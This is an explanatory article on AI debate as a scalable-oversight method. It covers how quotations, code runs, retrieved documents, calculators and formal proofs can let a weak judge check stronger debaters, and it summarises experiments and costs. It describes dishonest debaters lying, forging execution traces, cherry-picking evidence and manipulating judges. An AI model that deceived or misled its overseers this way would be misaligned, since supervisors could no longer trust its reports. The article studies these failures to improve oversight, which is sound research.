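# Checkable evidence in AI debate: code execution, retrieved documents and formal proofs

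## What is AI debate, and why check more than quotations?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two AI systems, called debaters, argue for different answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, reads the exchange and decides which debater is right. Training rewards the debaters for winning, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI.

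Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for methods by which a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a stronger AI system. Developers have long shaped language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce outputs they rate highly. This requires raters who can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot do this, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. For example, a rater who cannot follow a piece of chemistry cannot mark it down for being wrong. Supporters of debate hope that the same rater could follow an argument between two chemists, provided the outcome depends on something the rater can see without the chemists' help.

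### How a long dispute narrows to a short check

In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge to pick the agent "who said the most useful true thing". They based the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and said that only experiments could show where the claim holds.

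"AI safety via debate" first illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which is warmer and sounds better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, a problem the judge had not considered. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. It has followed a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both debaters play well, the outcome is evidence about the whole tree.

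A second example, about prime numbers, is more exact. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are up to some very large number x. The judge can test whether one number is prime but cannot test them all. Alice must state the count up to x and the count up to x/2, which commits her, by subtraction, to a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then gives the count up to the midpoint of that half, and Bob again picks out a faulty part. Each round halves the range, so a range of about a trillion numbers shrinks to a single number in 40 rounds. By then Alice has committed to calling that number prime or not prime, and the judge tests it to settle the debate. If Alice's first counts were correct, Bob cannot force her into a false statement.

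Irving and colleagues generalised the point with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. A judge who can run only reasonably fast (polynomial-time) computations can solve the problems in the class P without help. If one untrusted system can give the judge a solution to check, the judge can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With two perfect debaters and enough rounds, the judge can solve the problems in PSPACE, which includes every problem a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long the computation runs. Real debaters do not play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues offered the result only as an analogy.

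The prime-counting debate works because its last step is a fact that the judge can establish without trusting either side. Without such a fact, two debaters could argue indefinitely, as they could about a coin toss if nobody uncovered the coin. The judge also needs facts like this when the disputed material is too big to show in full, such as an enormous image or a large part of the web. Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small pieces of it, on condition that what they reveal "cannot be a lie".

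Their one experiment with machines took this condition to an extreme. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. When two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one dishonest, each declared a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. The debaters exchanged no words, and every pixel they revealed was a true fact about the image. Even so, the dishonest debater won 11.1% of the games by choosing which pixels to show.

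OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, describes a game for human players in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They may tell the judge anything, including lies, but each may also reveal one pixel, which the game guarantees is genuine. Testimony is a statement that the judge can only believe or disbelieve, such as "The centre of this rectangle is the cat's green eye". Verified evidence is a statement that a tool under the judge's control has confirmed, as the revealed pixel confirms that the spot is green. A tool check is one run of such a tool, whether it uncovers a pixel, searches a document for a sentence or executes a program.

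### Consultancy and the verified quotation

By 2023 researchers could test debate in ordinary language, and the standard check made by a tool was whether a quotation matched the source text. Michael and colleagues used questions about long science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The debaters read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the excerpts they chose. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations, and the interface highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were verbatim. Because the stories were fiction, the judge was unlikely to know the answers from elsewhere. The main experiment used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for future AI systems.

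To test whether an opponent helps, the experimenters also ran a version without one, called consultancy. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions, and half of the time the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person faces one expert who may be lying. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that it also resembles everyday chatbot use, where a user typically reviews a single model's answer.

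Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. Consultants quoted more new text per round than two debaters did together (402 characters against 362), so a shortage of quotations does not explain the difference. Although every excerpt shown was genuine, in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

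Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the same kind of contest with language models as the debaters. When a debater placed a passage between quotation tags, software searched the story for it and marked it as verified if it matched the text exactly, or unverified if it didn't. The judge's instructions were to trust only verified quotations. After three rounds, human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for judges who saw only the question and the two possible answers. With language models as judges, the best figures were 76% for debate and 54% for consultancy.

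Both comparisons are weaker evidence for debate than they look. The unaided judges had seen none of the story, so some of their 28-point deficit comes from missing information. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) calls consultancy a weak baseline, because its judges hear only the wrong side half of the time and debate need only show that hearing both sides is better than that.

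Both debaters and consultants had the quotation tool, so these headline numbers don't isolate the tool's effect. Khan and colleagues tested that separately, with the language model GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge did worse when debaters could argue but not quote, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments combined. So in this setting, adding arguments to verified quotations helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway because people find bare excerpts awkward to read. They also limited their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence. Without it, they wrote, a debater could invent an alternative story in which the wrong answer was right, and a judge without the text couldn't find out.

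Those results come from models that are now long out of date. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model, as debaters and gave them no hidden text to quote from. They argued about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. When weaker language models were the judges, results were mixed, and debate lowered accuracy in some settings. Human judges still did better with debate than with consultancy, but they were much less accurate than in 2024. The questions and judges differ too much from those of 2024 to tell how much of that drop is due to the lack of quotations.

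### What a matching quotation leaves unproved

A text match needs very little computation and is about as certain as a tool check can be, because the software only compares two strings of characters. It proves only that certain words occur in a certain text. If a character in a story says that she has never been to Mars, the match confirms that the sentence is there, but the judge has to learn from the debaters whether she is lying and whether the next page contradicts her. The judge's decision therefore depends a good deal on which excerpts the debaters pick. When human judges went wrong in Khan and colleagues' debates, the most common cause was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because it had chosen its quotations badly.

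Samuel Bowman of New York University and Anthropic, who co-authored both experiments, raised a different problem in a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Debaters quote from the story in every turn, so a debate that runs long enough will quote all of it. The judge can then read the story and ignore the debaters.

In practice, debaters came nowhere near that point. The human debates of Michael and colleagues revealed 3.5% of the story on average, partly because the judge's score dropped slightly with each extra round. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* set no limit on quoting, yet the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training. Bowman's point still matters because it shows how artificial the gap between judge and debaters is in these experiments. The judge could understand the story, but the experimenters have withheld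 it. An AI system that knows more chemistry than its supervisor, or reasons better, has an advantage that no amount of quoted text will remove.

Bowman's colleagues had just built a harder test, GPQA, with this in mind. People with PhD-level training wrote its questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and scientists from other fields do poorly on them even after searching the web for half an hour or more. Many of the questions draw on practical knowledge that specialists do not generally write down, so there may be no sentence anywhere for a debater to quote.

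### From citing sources to running code

Some of the thinking about better evidence is older than the quotation experiments. It began with systems that cite their sources.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to search the web, follow links and copy out passages as references for its answers. The references were meant to help human raters, who can judge whether a passage supports a technical claim much more easily than whether the claim is true, which can take expertise and research. Raters also agree with one another more often about whether a passage supports a claim. But such training rewards whatever raters find convincing. Nakano and colleagues warned that it gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick references, even ones that misrepresent the evidence as a whole, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.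 WebGPT already tended to accept the assumptions in a question and sometimes relied on very poor pages, and one of its answers affirmed that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the system that having models cite their sources would eventually "not be enough to evaluate factual accuracy". Both the paper and the announcement suggested debate as a remedy. If one model searches for evidence in favour of a claim and another searches for evidence against it, the second can present a passage that the first left out. Text matching can't reveal the omission because it checks only the passages a model quotes.

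A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a quotation from a page found through Google Search. Software constrains the model as it quotes so that the words match the source exactly. Menick and colleagues described this kind of answering as a component that others could build into larger schemes, including debate.

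A quotation can support an answer that isn't true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an article on the company's slogan. The quotation and the article were both accurate, but the model had taken an advertisement literally. The task encouraged this mistake by requiring a supporting quotation, because web pages don't generally say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

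Other claims are hard to prove with quotations because of their logical form. Menick and colleagues gave the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Proving this with excerpts would require going through the occupations of every president. In a debate, the judge can instead accept the claim if an opponent with a strong incentive to find a counterexample fails to produce one. Their other example was the statistical claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". A single counterexample can't refute this claim, and they said only that such claims need stronger protocols. A short program could check it by counting the articles, if the judge could run the program.

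The proposal to run programs during debates dates from November 2023, when Michael and colleagues suggested that the type of evidence should depend on the subject. Debates about computer programs would need an interpreter (software that executes code), and debates about open-ended questions would need links to web pages. For unsettled scientific questions, debaters might even propose real-world experiments for the judge to perform.

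In his talk a month later, Bowman turned the suggestion into a general requirement. A debater who makes a factual claim about the world should back it with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run to see whether it produces the promised output. According to his slides, evidence "should be checkable by the judge". He gave this as the reason why competing for the judge's approval need not lead debaters to make things up. He also wanted the judge to stay at 50-50 when neither side had made a full case, even if one had plainly argued better, and he kept the opposing debater as a further safeguard.

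That is a stricter standard than the one from 2018, when an opponent's failure to answer could decide the debate, but it has a drawback. Bowman conceded that his protocol does not work if the simplest full argument for the right answer is too complex for any judge. The halving debate over prime numbers handles such a case because the judge never sees the full argument.

Khan and colleagues reached a similar view from the limits of their own experiment. They expected debates in mathematics to need simulators and debates in physics to rest on experimental data. They were less sure how to handle knowledge that a model absorbed in training and cannot trace to a source, because there may be no tool that can verify it. Sudhir and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the debaters had a calculator but the judge did not. They named code execution, web search and formal verification as more complex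 tools for later experiments. In formal verification, software checks every step of an argument written in a strict logical language. They thought formal verification might arise naturally in debates over FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematical problems.

Experiments have changed more slowly than proposals. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward (RLAIF). One of its prompts for a judge of mathematical solutions states that nobody has code execution, search or a calculator. The judge must reject any solution that relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, and is warned that the system it is judging may cite results that do not exist. A judge with a search tool could look up the theorem instead.

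## Which claims can a tool settle cheaply, and what does each check leave open?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a debate that one run of a short program would have settled. A language model had written the program for a coding-contest problem. A second model, assigned to assess it, correctly pointed out that the program fails when the input is 0, printing 4 instead of 1. The judge, a weaker model that could not run code, drew up a table of test cases in which the program printed 1 for that input because of a special rule that the program does not contain. The judge declared the program correct with 99% confidence.

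### One exchange, step by step

With a tool, the same dispute could go as follows.

1. The critic states a claim and names a check that could prove it wrong: the program gives the wrong answer for 0, so run it on 0.
2. The judge's own tool runs the check. It takes the program from the original answer and not from the critic's copy, so the critic cannot slip in a changed line.
3. The result enters the transcript, next to the exact code and input. The program printed 4.
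4. The model that wrote the program replies. It can dispute the relevance of the result, for instance by arguing that the problem never allows 0 as an input. It can also name a check of its own, such as fetching the problem statement to see which inputs it allows.
5. The judge weighs the result and the replies, and gives a verdict.

In the real debate, the critic wrongly said that the program would print 0. Running it would have corrected that mistake and still shown that the program was wrong.

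This exchange combines Bowman's demand for code that the judge can run with a rule from debate theory that lets an opponent either accept a claim or force a check of it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) gives the rule a mathematical form. One system makes a claim about the next step of a computation. If the other system accepts the claim, the computation continues. If it disputes the claim, the debate stops and the judge consults an oracle, a source that answers narrow questions. Whichever side was right about that claim wins the debate.

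Most claims in such a debate never need a check. Irving and colleagues noticed this in their cat-or-dog game. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can win by revealing that pixel, so by leaving it hidden he in effect admits that she is right.

The rules have to let the honest debater request the check it needs. In the experiment with handwritten digits, debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and Irving and colleagues thought this restriction was probably the reason. An honest debater could have refuted an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules did not allow it.

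### Who holds the tool?

Whether the debaters, the judge or both can use the tool matters a good deal. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the debaters had reference sources and cited their web addresses, but were warned in their instructions that the judge "may have limited access to evidence". Using a tool can make the debaters' arguments better informed, but a judge who cannot open the link has only the debaters' word that the page exists and supports the claim. The same goes for a calculator that only the debaters can use.

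Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, gave the tool to the judge instead. They trained language models to write and run Python code while assessing answers, without debaters. In their main example, a user asks for a poem of at least 350 words. A judge that only reads the poem puts its length at 392 words and passes it, while a judge with the tool counts 321 and fails it.

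A judge working alone has to choose the right check itself. Counting words is an obvious check when the request mentions a word count, but a judge may not try the input 0 until a critic suggests it. Xu and colleagues allowed their judge three runs per assessment, and also had to teach it when not to use the tool. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, it could earn the full reward only if it didn't use the tool.

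When both the critic and the judge have tools, they can divide the work. The critic can try a million inputs and report the one that fails, and the judge can confirm the failure with a single run. The quotation experiments worked in roughly this way, since the debaters read the whole story and the software only had to look for one passage.

### What each kind of check costs and establishes

A check usually costs little compared with the debate around it. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic charged developers one cent per web search and five cents per hour of running code beyond a free daily allowance. Under the five-minute minimum in its October 2025 documentation, a short run cost about 0.4 cents. Developers pay separately for the model that reads the results. Elasky and colleagues estimated that a full debate cost about 6 cents for a coding problem with two mid-sized open models, and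 $1.55 for a visual puzzle with two versions of Claude Opus. Neither estimate includes the cost of producing the original answer.

| Type of evidence | What the tool runs | What success establishes | What stays open | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Arithmetic or a count on given inputs | The result follows from those inputs | Whether the inputs are right, and whether this is the right calculation | Under 1 cent |
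| Program run on one input | The program, once | What the program outputs for that input | Whether that output is correct, and what happens on every other input | Under 1 cent for a short run |
| Test suite | The program on a list of inputs, each with an expected output | The program passes those tests | Inputs outside the list, and mistakes in the tests | Often under 1 cent to run, but more to write good tests |
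| Retrieved document | A search or download, then a text match | The document exists and contains the words | Whether the document is true, up to date and representative | About 1 cent, plus the cost of reading it |
| Statistical analysis | The analyst's code on the same data | The code produces the reported numbers | Whether the data are sound, and whether other reasonable methods agree | Often cents to rerun, and about $10 for a fresh analysis by an AI agent |
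| Formal proof | A proof assistant, software that checks every step | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what the debater claimed in words | Often cents to check, but possibly far more to write |

Even the poem's word count depends on a choice about what counts as one word. The judge's code splits the text at spaces, so it counts "blue-green" as one word. That choice hardly matters when the poem is 29 words short, but it could change the verdict if only one word were missing.

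Running a program is more reliable than having a model read it. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) examined the mistakes 14 language models made when trying to find bugs by reasoning about code. In 27% of the cases where a model missed a bug, it had correctly described how the bug worked and then dismissed it. This percentage is approximate because another language model sorted the mistakes into categories. The models also reported bugs that did not exist, most often because of errors in their analysis.

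Critics make similar mistakes. In another debate that Elasky and colleagues describe, the critic worked through a correct program by hand, skipped a line that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program printed -1 instead of the correct output, 3. The program's author pointed out the skipped line, but the critic repeated the same mistake. Running the program once would have shown that it prints 3. Critics wrongly rejected correct answers in 3.0% to 10.7% of the coding debates, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% of the debates about visual puzzles. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to how plausible an invented run looks to a reader who isn't running the program.

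A program can also run without errors and give a wrong answer. *RePro* (2026), which concerns computer-generated mathematics problems, found solution programs that did this. To use a run, the judge needs another way to know the correct output. In the dispute about the input 0, the tool can show that the program prints 4, but someone still has to work out that the correct answer is 1.

The expected outputs in a test suite can be wrong too. Elasky and colleagues audited BigCodeBench, a widely used collection of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and flagged problems in 646 of them (57%). The most common problem was an ambiguous specification of what the code should do. Other tasks had faulty tests, or tests so weak that a trivial program could pass them. Language models did most of the reviewing, so the total is an estimate, but the audit independently found nine of ten problems that users had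 already reported publicly.

One of the flawed tasks is to return a series of dates, including both the start and end dates. For 1 to 10 January, that makes ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge approved them, but they failed the test. A critic in such a debate can therefore correctly report that a program fails its tests and still be wrong to blame the program.

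Rerunning a statistical analysis can confirm every number in it without settling whether the data support its conclusion. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave AI agents a dataset and a hypothesis to test. The agents chose how to clean the data, which variables to include and which statistical method to use. Each reported whether the data supported the hypothesis and submitted code that others could rerun. A judge who reran the code could catch an invented number, but would not learn whether other reasonable choices lead to a different answer.

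*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) assigned AI agents opposing beliefs before they analysed the same data. On questions from political science, public health, psychology and biology, the agents often reached opposite conclusions by trying different kinds of analysis. Earlier studies that it cites are somewhat reassuring, because slanted wording alone shifted the results only modestly and agents inflated their estimates only when explicitly instructed to. But a debater trained to win has a lasting incentive to look for the analysis that suits its side.

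Human researchers also disagree when they analyze the same data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) cites a study in which 73 teams tested one hypothesis about social policy and could not agree whether the effect was positive or negative. In the paper's own experiment, 150 AI agents each tested six hypotheses about the stock market. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, or roughly $10 per agent, including rounds in which the agents reviewed one another's work. At that price, a judge could order ten new analyses for about $100 and see how many agree with the debater's.

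The steps of a formal proof leave no such freedom, but someone has to translate the claim into formal language, and the translation may not match what the debater said. When the claim is about a program, a sound formal specification has to reject wrong outputs. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this by having a language model insert a single bug into correct programs and checking whether the specifications rejected the wrong outputs that resulted.

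### Why one failing input is easier to check than none

One run can prove that some input breaks a program, but to prove by running the program that no input breaks it, the judge would have to try every possible input. A program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying them all at a million runs per second would take more than 580,000 years.

Suppose that a program fails on one input in a million, and the judge tests it on 1,000 inputs chosen at random. Each test has a 0.999999 chance of missing the fault, so the chance that at least one test finds it is:

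1 − 0.999999^1000 ≈ 0.001

The judge finds the fault about 0.1% of the time. The judge would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of finding it. A critic who knows the failing input can demonstrate the fault in one run.

Three million tests may still be affordable. If each takes a thousandth of a second, they take 50 minutes and cost about four cents at the price above, provided the judge can check each output automatically. Random testing becomes impractical when faults are much rarer. If one input in a billion billion fails, the same program would have to run for about 95 million years to give a 95% chance of finding the fault, while the critic would still need only one run to demonstrate it.

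Widely used software contains faults that automated tests almost never trigger. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old security flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. A test can run a faulty line without creating the conditions that make it fail.

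Debate can use this asymmetry. Irving and colleagues express a two-step debate as a formula: there is an x such that, for every y, the judge's test returns yes. For example, Alice chooses a program x, Bob looks for an input y that breaks it, and the judge tests only the input Bob names. If Bob searches perfectly and finds no such input, the program works on every input.

Real opponents miss things, so the judge has to consider how likely this opponent was to find a fault. Suppose the judge starts with a 50% probability that the program has a fault triggered by one input in a million. If 1,000 random tests all pass, that probability falls by only 0.025 percentage points. If an opponent who finds such faults nine times out of ten looks for one and reports nothing, the probability falls to about 9%. Silence from an opponent who cannot find such faults, or has some reason to keep quiet, gives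 the judge almost no information.

Mathematicians use the same asymmetry when they refute a general statement with a counterexample. Showing that the counterexample works sometimes requires a proof. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trained one language model to suggest counterexamples and another to prove in Lean 4, a proof assistant, that they work.

Random tests are better evidence of how often a program fails. If 1,000 random tests all pass, the judge can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than about 0.3% of inputs. A single failing input from the critic is very little evidence of the failure rate, because the critic went looking for it. The judge should therefore establish early whether the dispute is about whether the program ever fails or how often it fails. The judge's tool should pick the random inputs, since a debater could pick easy ones.

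### Three links between a result and an answer

Suppose the question is whether a hospital should adopt a program that recommends drug doses. A debater in favour claims that the program never recommends an overdose. The debater proposes checking this by running the program on the records of 10,000 past patients and comparing each recommended dose with the safe maximum for that patient. The judge's tool runs the check and finds no dose above the maximum.

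For this to count in favour of adopting the program, three things have to be true:

- The result is real.
- The result supports the claim that the program never recommends an overdose.
- The claim bears on whether the hospital should adopt the program.

If nobody has tampered with the tool, its result shows the judge only that this program recommended no overdose for any of these patients.

Whether the result supports the claim depends on which patients are in the records. If the records all come from adult wards, they include no newborns, whose safe doses are much smaller. The opponent can point this out and ask the judge to run the program on the details of a three-kilogram baby. If the program recommends too much, the claim is false, even though the first result was genuine. If the dose is safe, the claim has passed one more check, but "never" still covers many patients whose details nobody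 has run through the program.

Even a true claim might not decide the question. A program might avoid recommending overdoses by recommending doses too small to work, or it might be so slow that nurses stop using it. The opponent may therefore accept the claim about overdoses and still argue against adopting the program. The judge then needs to know what the hospital wants from the program, which repeating the overdose check won't show.

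Suppose, as a rough example, that a judge is 90% sure a reported result is real. If it is, the judge sees a 70% chance that it supports the claim and, if it does, a 60% chance that the claim is enough to decide the question. Multiplying these gives a 38% chance that the whole argument holds. If a tool check raises the 90% to 99.9%, that chance rises only to 42%.

### Claims that no current tool settles

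Tools can't settle some claims, such as forecasts, but they can often confirm facts that bear on them. If two debaters disagree about whether a new tax will reduce smoking over the next ten years, no document contains the answer yet. A tool can look up what happened after earlier taxes, or rerun one debater's economic model. Rerunning the model shows what it predicts, but not whether the prediction will come true.

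Forecasts are awkward to debate because they usually rest on many pieces of weak evidence, and a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's points. Irving and colleagues recognised that this is unfair when an argument combines many weak points without depending on any single one. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They also warned that people often find arguments built from many weak points hard to judge.

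Claims about cause and effect are hard to settle with a tool when nobody has collected the data. Bowman gives the example of asking an AI system to suggest molecules that might treat a new disease. A tool could check each molecule's chemical formula or retrieve studies of similar drugs, but neither check would show that the molecule cures patients, because none have taken it. Someone would have to run an experiment, which could take years and cost far more than any check in the table.

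Value judgments are different again, because the debaters may agree on every fact. Two debaters could accept the same estimates of how many lives a lower speed limit would save and how much longer journeys would take, and still disagree about whether the change is worthwhile. Irving and colleagues thought one could reasonably believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They were unsure whether people can be talked out of a first moral reaction that is wrong. To find out, they proposed choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and testing whether the bias changes as debates grow from one step to two or three.

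## What happened when debaters were given code traces or calculators?

Very few experiments have put tools like these into an actual debate. Two came close, one by giving debaters records of running code and the other by giving them calculators. In both, the judge could not run anything.

### Non-programmers judge a program's output

In 2024 a team at New York University tried to set up debates in which the judge lacked a skill, rather than access to a text as in earlier experiments. The team's account, *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, describes judges with no programming experience. Each judge saw a short Python function, an input, and two possible outputs, one of them made up by GPT-4, and had to decide which output the function produces. Language models argued for both outputs in a debate, or for one picked at random in a consultancy. The judges could search the web with Bing, but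 they could not run the function.

Five people who had judged debates for Khan and colleagues took part in two pilots. In each pilot, they each judged two debates and two consultancies, drawn from the same four questions.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | HumanEval (short, fairly easy functions) | APPS, "interview" level (much harder) |
| Debaters and consultants | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
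| Record of the running code | None | Genuine for the honest side, falsified for the dishonest side |
| Correct verdicts in debates | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts in consultancies | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average probability given to the correct answer, debates | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average probability given to the correct answer, consultancies | 82% | 70% |
| Average searches per debate | 1.6 | 1.9 |
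| Average searches per consultancy | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Debate did worse in both pilots, but the samples are tiny. If the first pilot's two wrong verdicts had been distributed at random among its 20 sessions, there would have been about a 24% chance of both occurring in debates.

Both of those errors also concerned the same function. It looks like a routine for converting a number to another base, but it subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it. Given 8 and base 3, it returns 222. A real conversion would give 22, which was one of the two answers on offer, so a debater could argue plausibly for 22 by describing what the function seems to be for. Running the function once would have shown which answer was correct.

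Most of the lies were much less convincing than that. One function counted the sentences beginning with the word "I" in the text "Hello world". A consultant assigned to argue for the answer 1 appealed to a "unique, conceptual logic embedded within the function", and the judge took this as a sign that the consultant had no real evidence. In another session, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible.

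For the second pilot, the team chose harder questions and tried to make the arguments more concrete. They ran each function beforehand and recorded an execution trace, a step-by-step log of its variables' values. The honest model received the genuine trace in its prompt, while the dishonest model received a version that a separate copy of Claude 3 Opus had rewritten to support the wrong answer.

The base-conversion function shows how such a forgery could work, although the first pilot had no traces. A genuine trace would show the number going from 8 to 5 to 2 to −1 while the output grows from 2 to 22 to 222. A forged trace could show the number going from 8 to 2 to 0, with the output stopping at 22. The two traces differ at the first step, and a judge who knew that the function subtracts 3 from 8 could tell which was forged.

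However, the judges saw only what the models wrote about the traces and had no verified log to check it against. One judge believed a consultant who kept repeating the final contents of a list, because it "provided the same evidence no matter how I asked questions". The consultant's answer was correct, but a model could have repeated figures from a forged trace just as consistently.

The team noticed that the traces improved the quality of the arguments only slightly. The models still made obvious mistakes, such as one consultant's claim that 14 is less than 5.

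The falsified trace also had hardly any chance to mislead a judge in a consultancy, because only two of the ten consultants were dishonest. Judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 65.6% when the consultant was honest, 87.5% when it was dishonest and 70% overall, and those averages fit only that split. The 87.5% average also means that neither dishonest consultant persuaded the judge, so the one wrong verdict came from a judge who disbelieved an honest consultant.

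Access to a search engine did not make up for the missing interpreter. Judges rarely used the search engine, and some searched for a single variable name, not realising that programmers can name variables anything. The team found this discouraging. Without an outside check, a dishonest debater should be able to invent its own rules for Python and apply them consistently, much as Khan and colleagues feared that a debater could invent an alternative story. A reader of the post suggested that judges ask both models what to search for.

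The team dropped the design because they could not get the model to lie competently. On easy questions, Claude 3 Opus refused to help or switched to the correct answer if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone. On hard questions, it argued for wrong answers more readily, but the honest side also made many more mistakes. The team had not tried fine-tuning a model to deceive, or using one without the usual training against lying.

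They did not count the result against debate, and their reasoning is sound. Judges who knew no programming were right in 19 of 20 consultancies, so debate had almost no room to improve their accuracy.

We can learn even less from the pilots about verified evidence, and adding an interpreter would not have fixed that. The question was what a function returns for one input, so a judge who could run the function could have got the answer immediately and ignored the debaters.

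### A calculator that only the debaters could use

In their calculator experiment, Sudhir and colleagues used 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku argued both with and without a simple calculator. DeepSeek-V3 argued only without one, because its tool calls were unreliable. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a weaker model with no calculator.

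Sudhir and colleagues think that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They imagine a judge who believes whatever an AI system says. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time, so this gullible judge would score very well without supervising anything. They ask how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Their measure, the agent score difference (ASD), is:

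ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the system argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the system argues for that. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. An ASD of zero means that the system does equally well arguing for either answer, and a negative ASD means that it does better arguing for the false one. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations.

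A logarithm becomes infinite when a probability reaches zero, so the published results use a version based on squared errors (the Brier score). It simplifies to twice the difference between p(true) and p(false), so it ranges from −2 to 2. The example above scores 0.4.

On this scale, four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. The judge alone scored 1.24, which is the score a system would get by arguing for whatever the judge already believed. Consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37.

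The judge did modestly better with debate than alone. When both debaters speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side is honest, so the score converts directly into the average probability the judge gave the correct answer. That probability was about 81% for the judge alone and about 85% after a debate. With 100 questions and a single judge model, a four-point difference is suggestive at best, and Sudhir and colleagues call the experiment small and demonstrative.

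The gap between debate and consultancy is much larger, mostly because consultancy hurt the judge's performance. By asking questions, the judge seems to have given the consultant more chances to manipulate it, since a judge that read one argument and asked nothing scored 1.23, almost the same as a judge that read no argument. The prompts may also have contributed. Consultants were instructed to answer "with the sole goal of convincing" the judge, while the systems that made a single argument used the debaters' prompt.

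Each method has one overall score that combines systems with a calculator and systems without one, so these figures don't isolate the calculator's effect. Measuring that effect would require comparing debates between the same Claude models with and without the calculator.

The calculators could also be expected to have only a small effect, because the wrong answers were unlikely to contain simple addition mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those answers, and its instructions said that the debaters would have calculators and told it to look for conceptual errors instead, such as reading "4 more than last time" as if last time had been 4 more.

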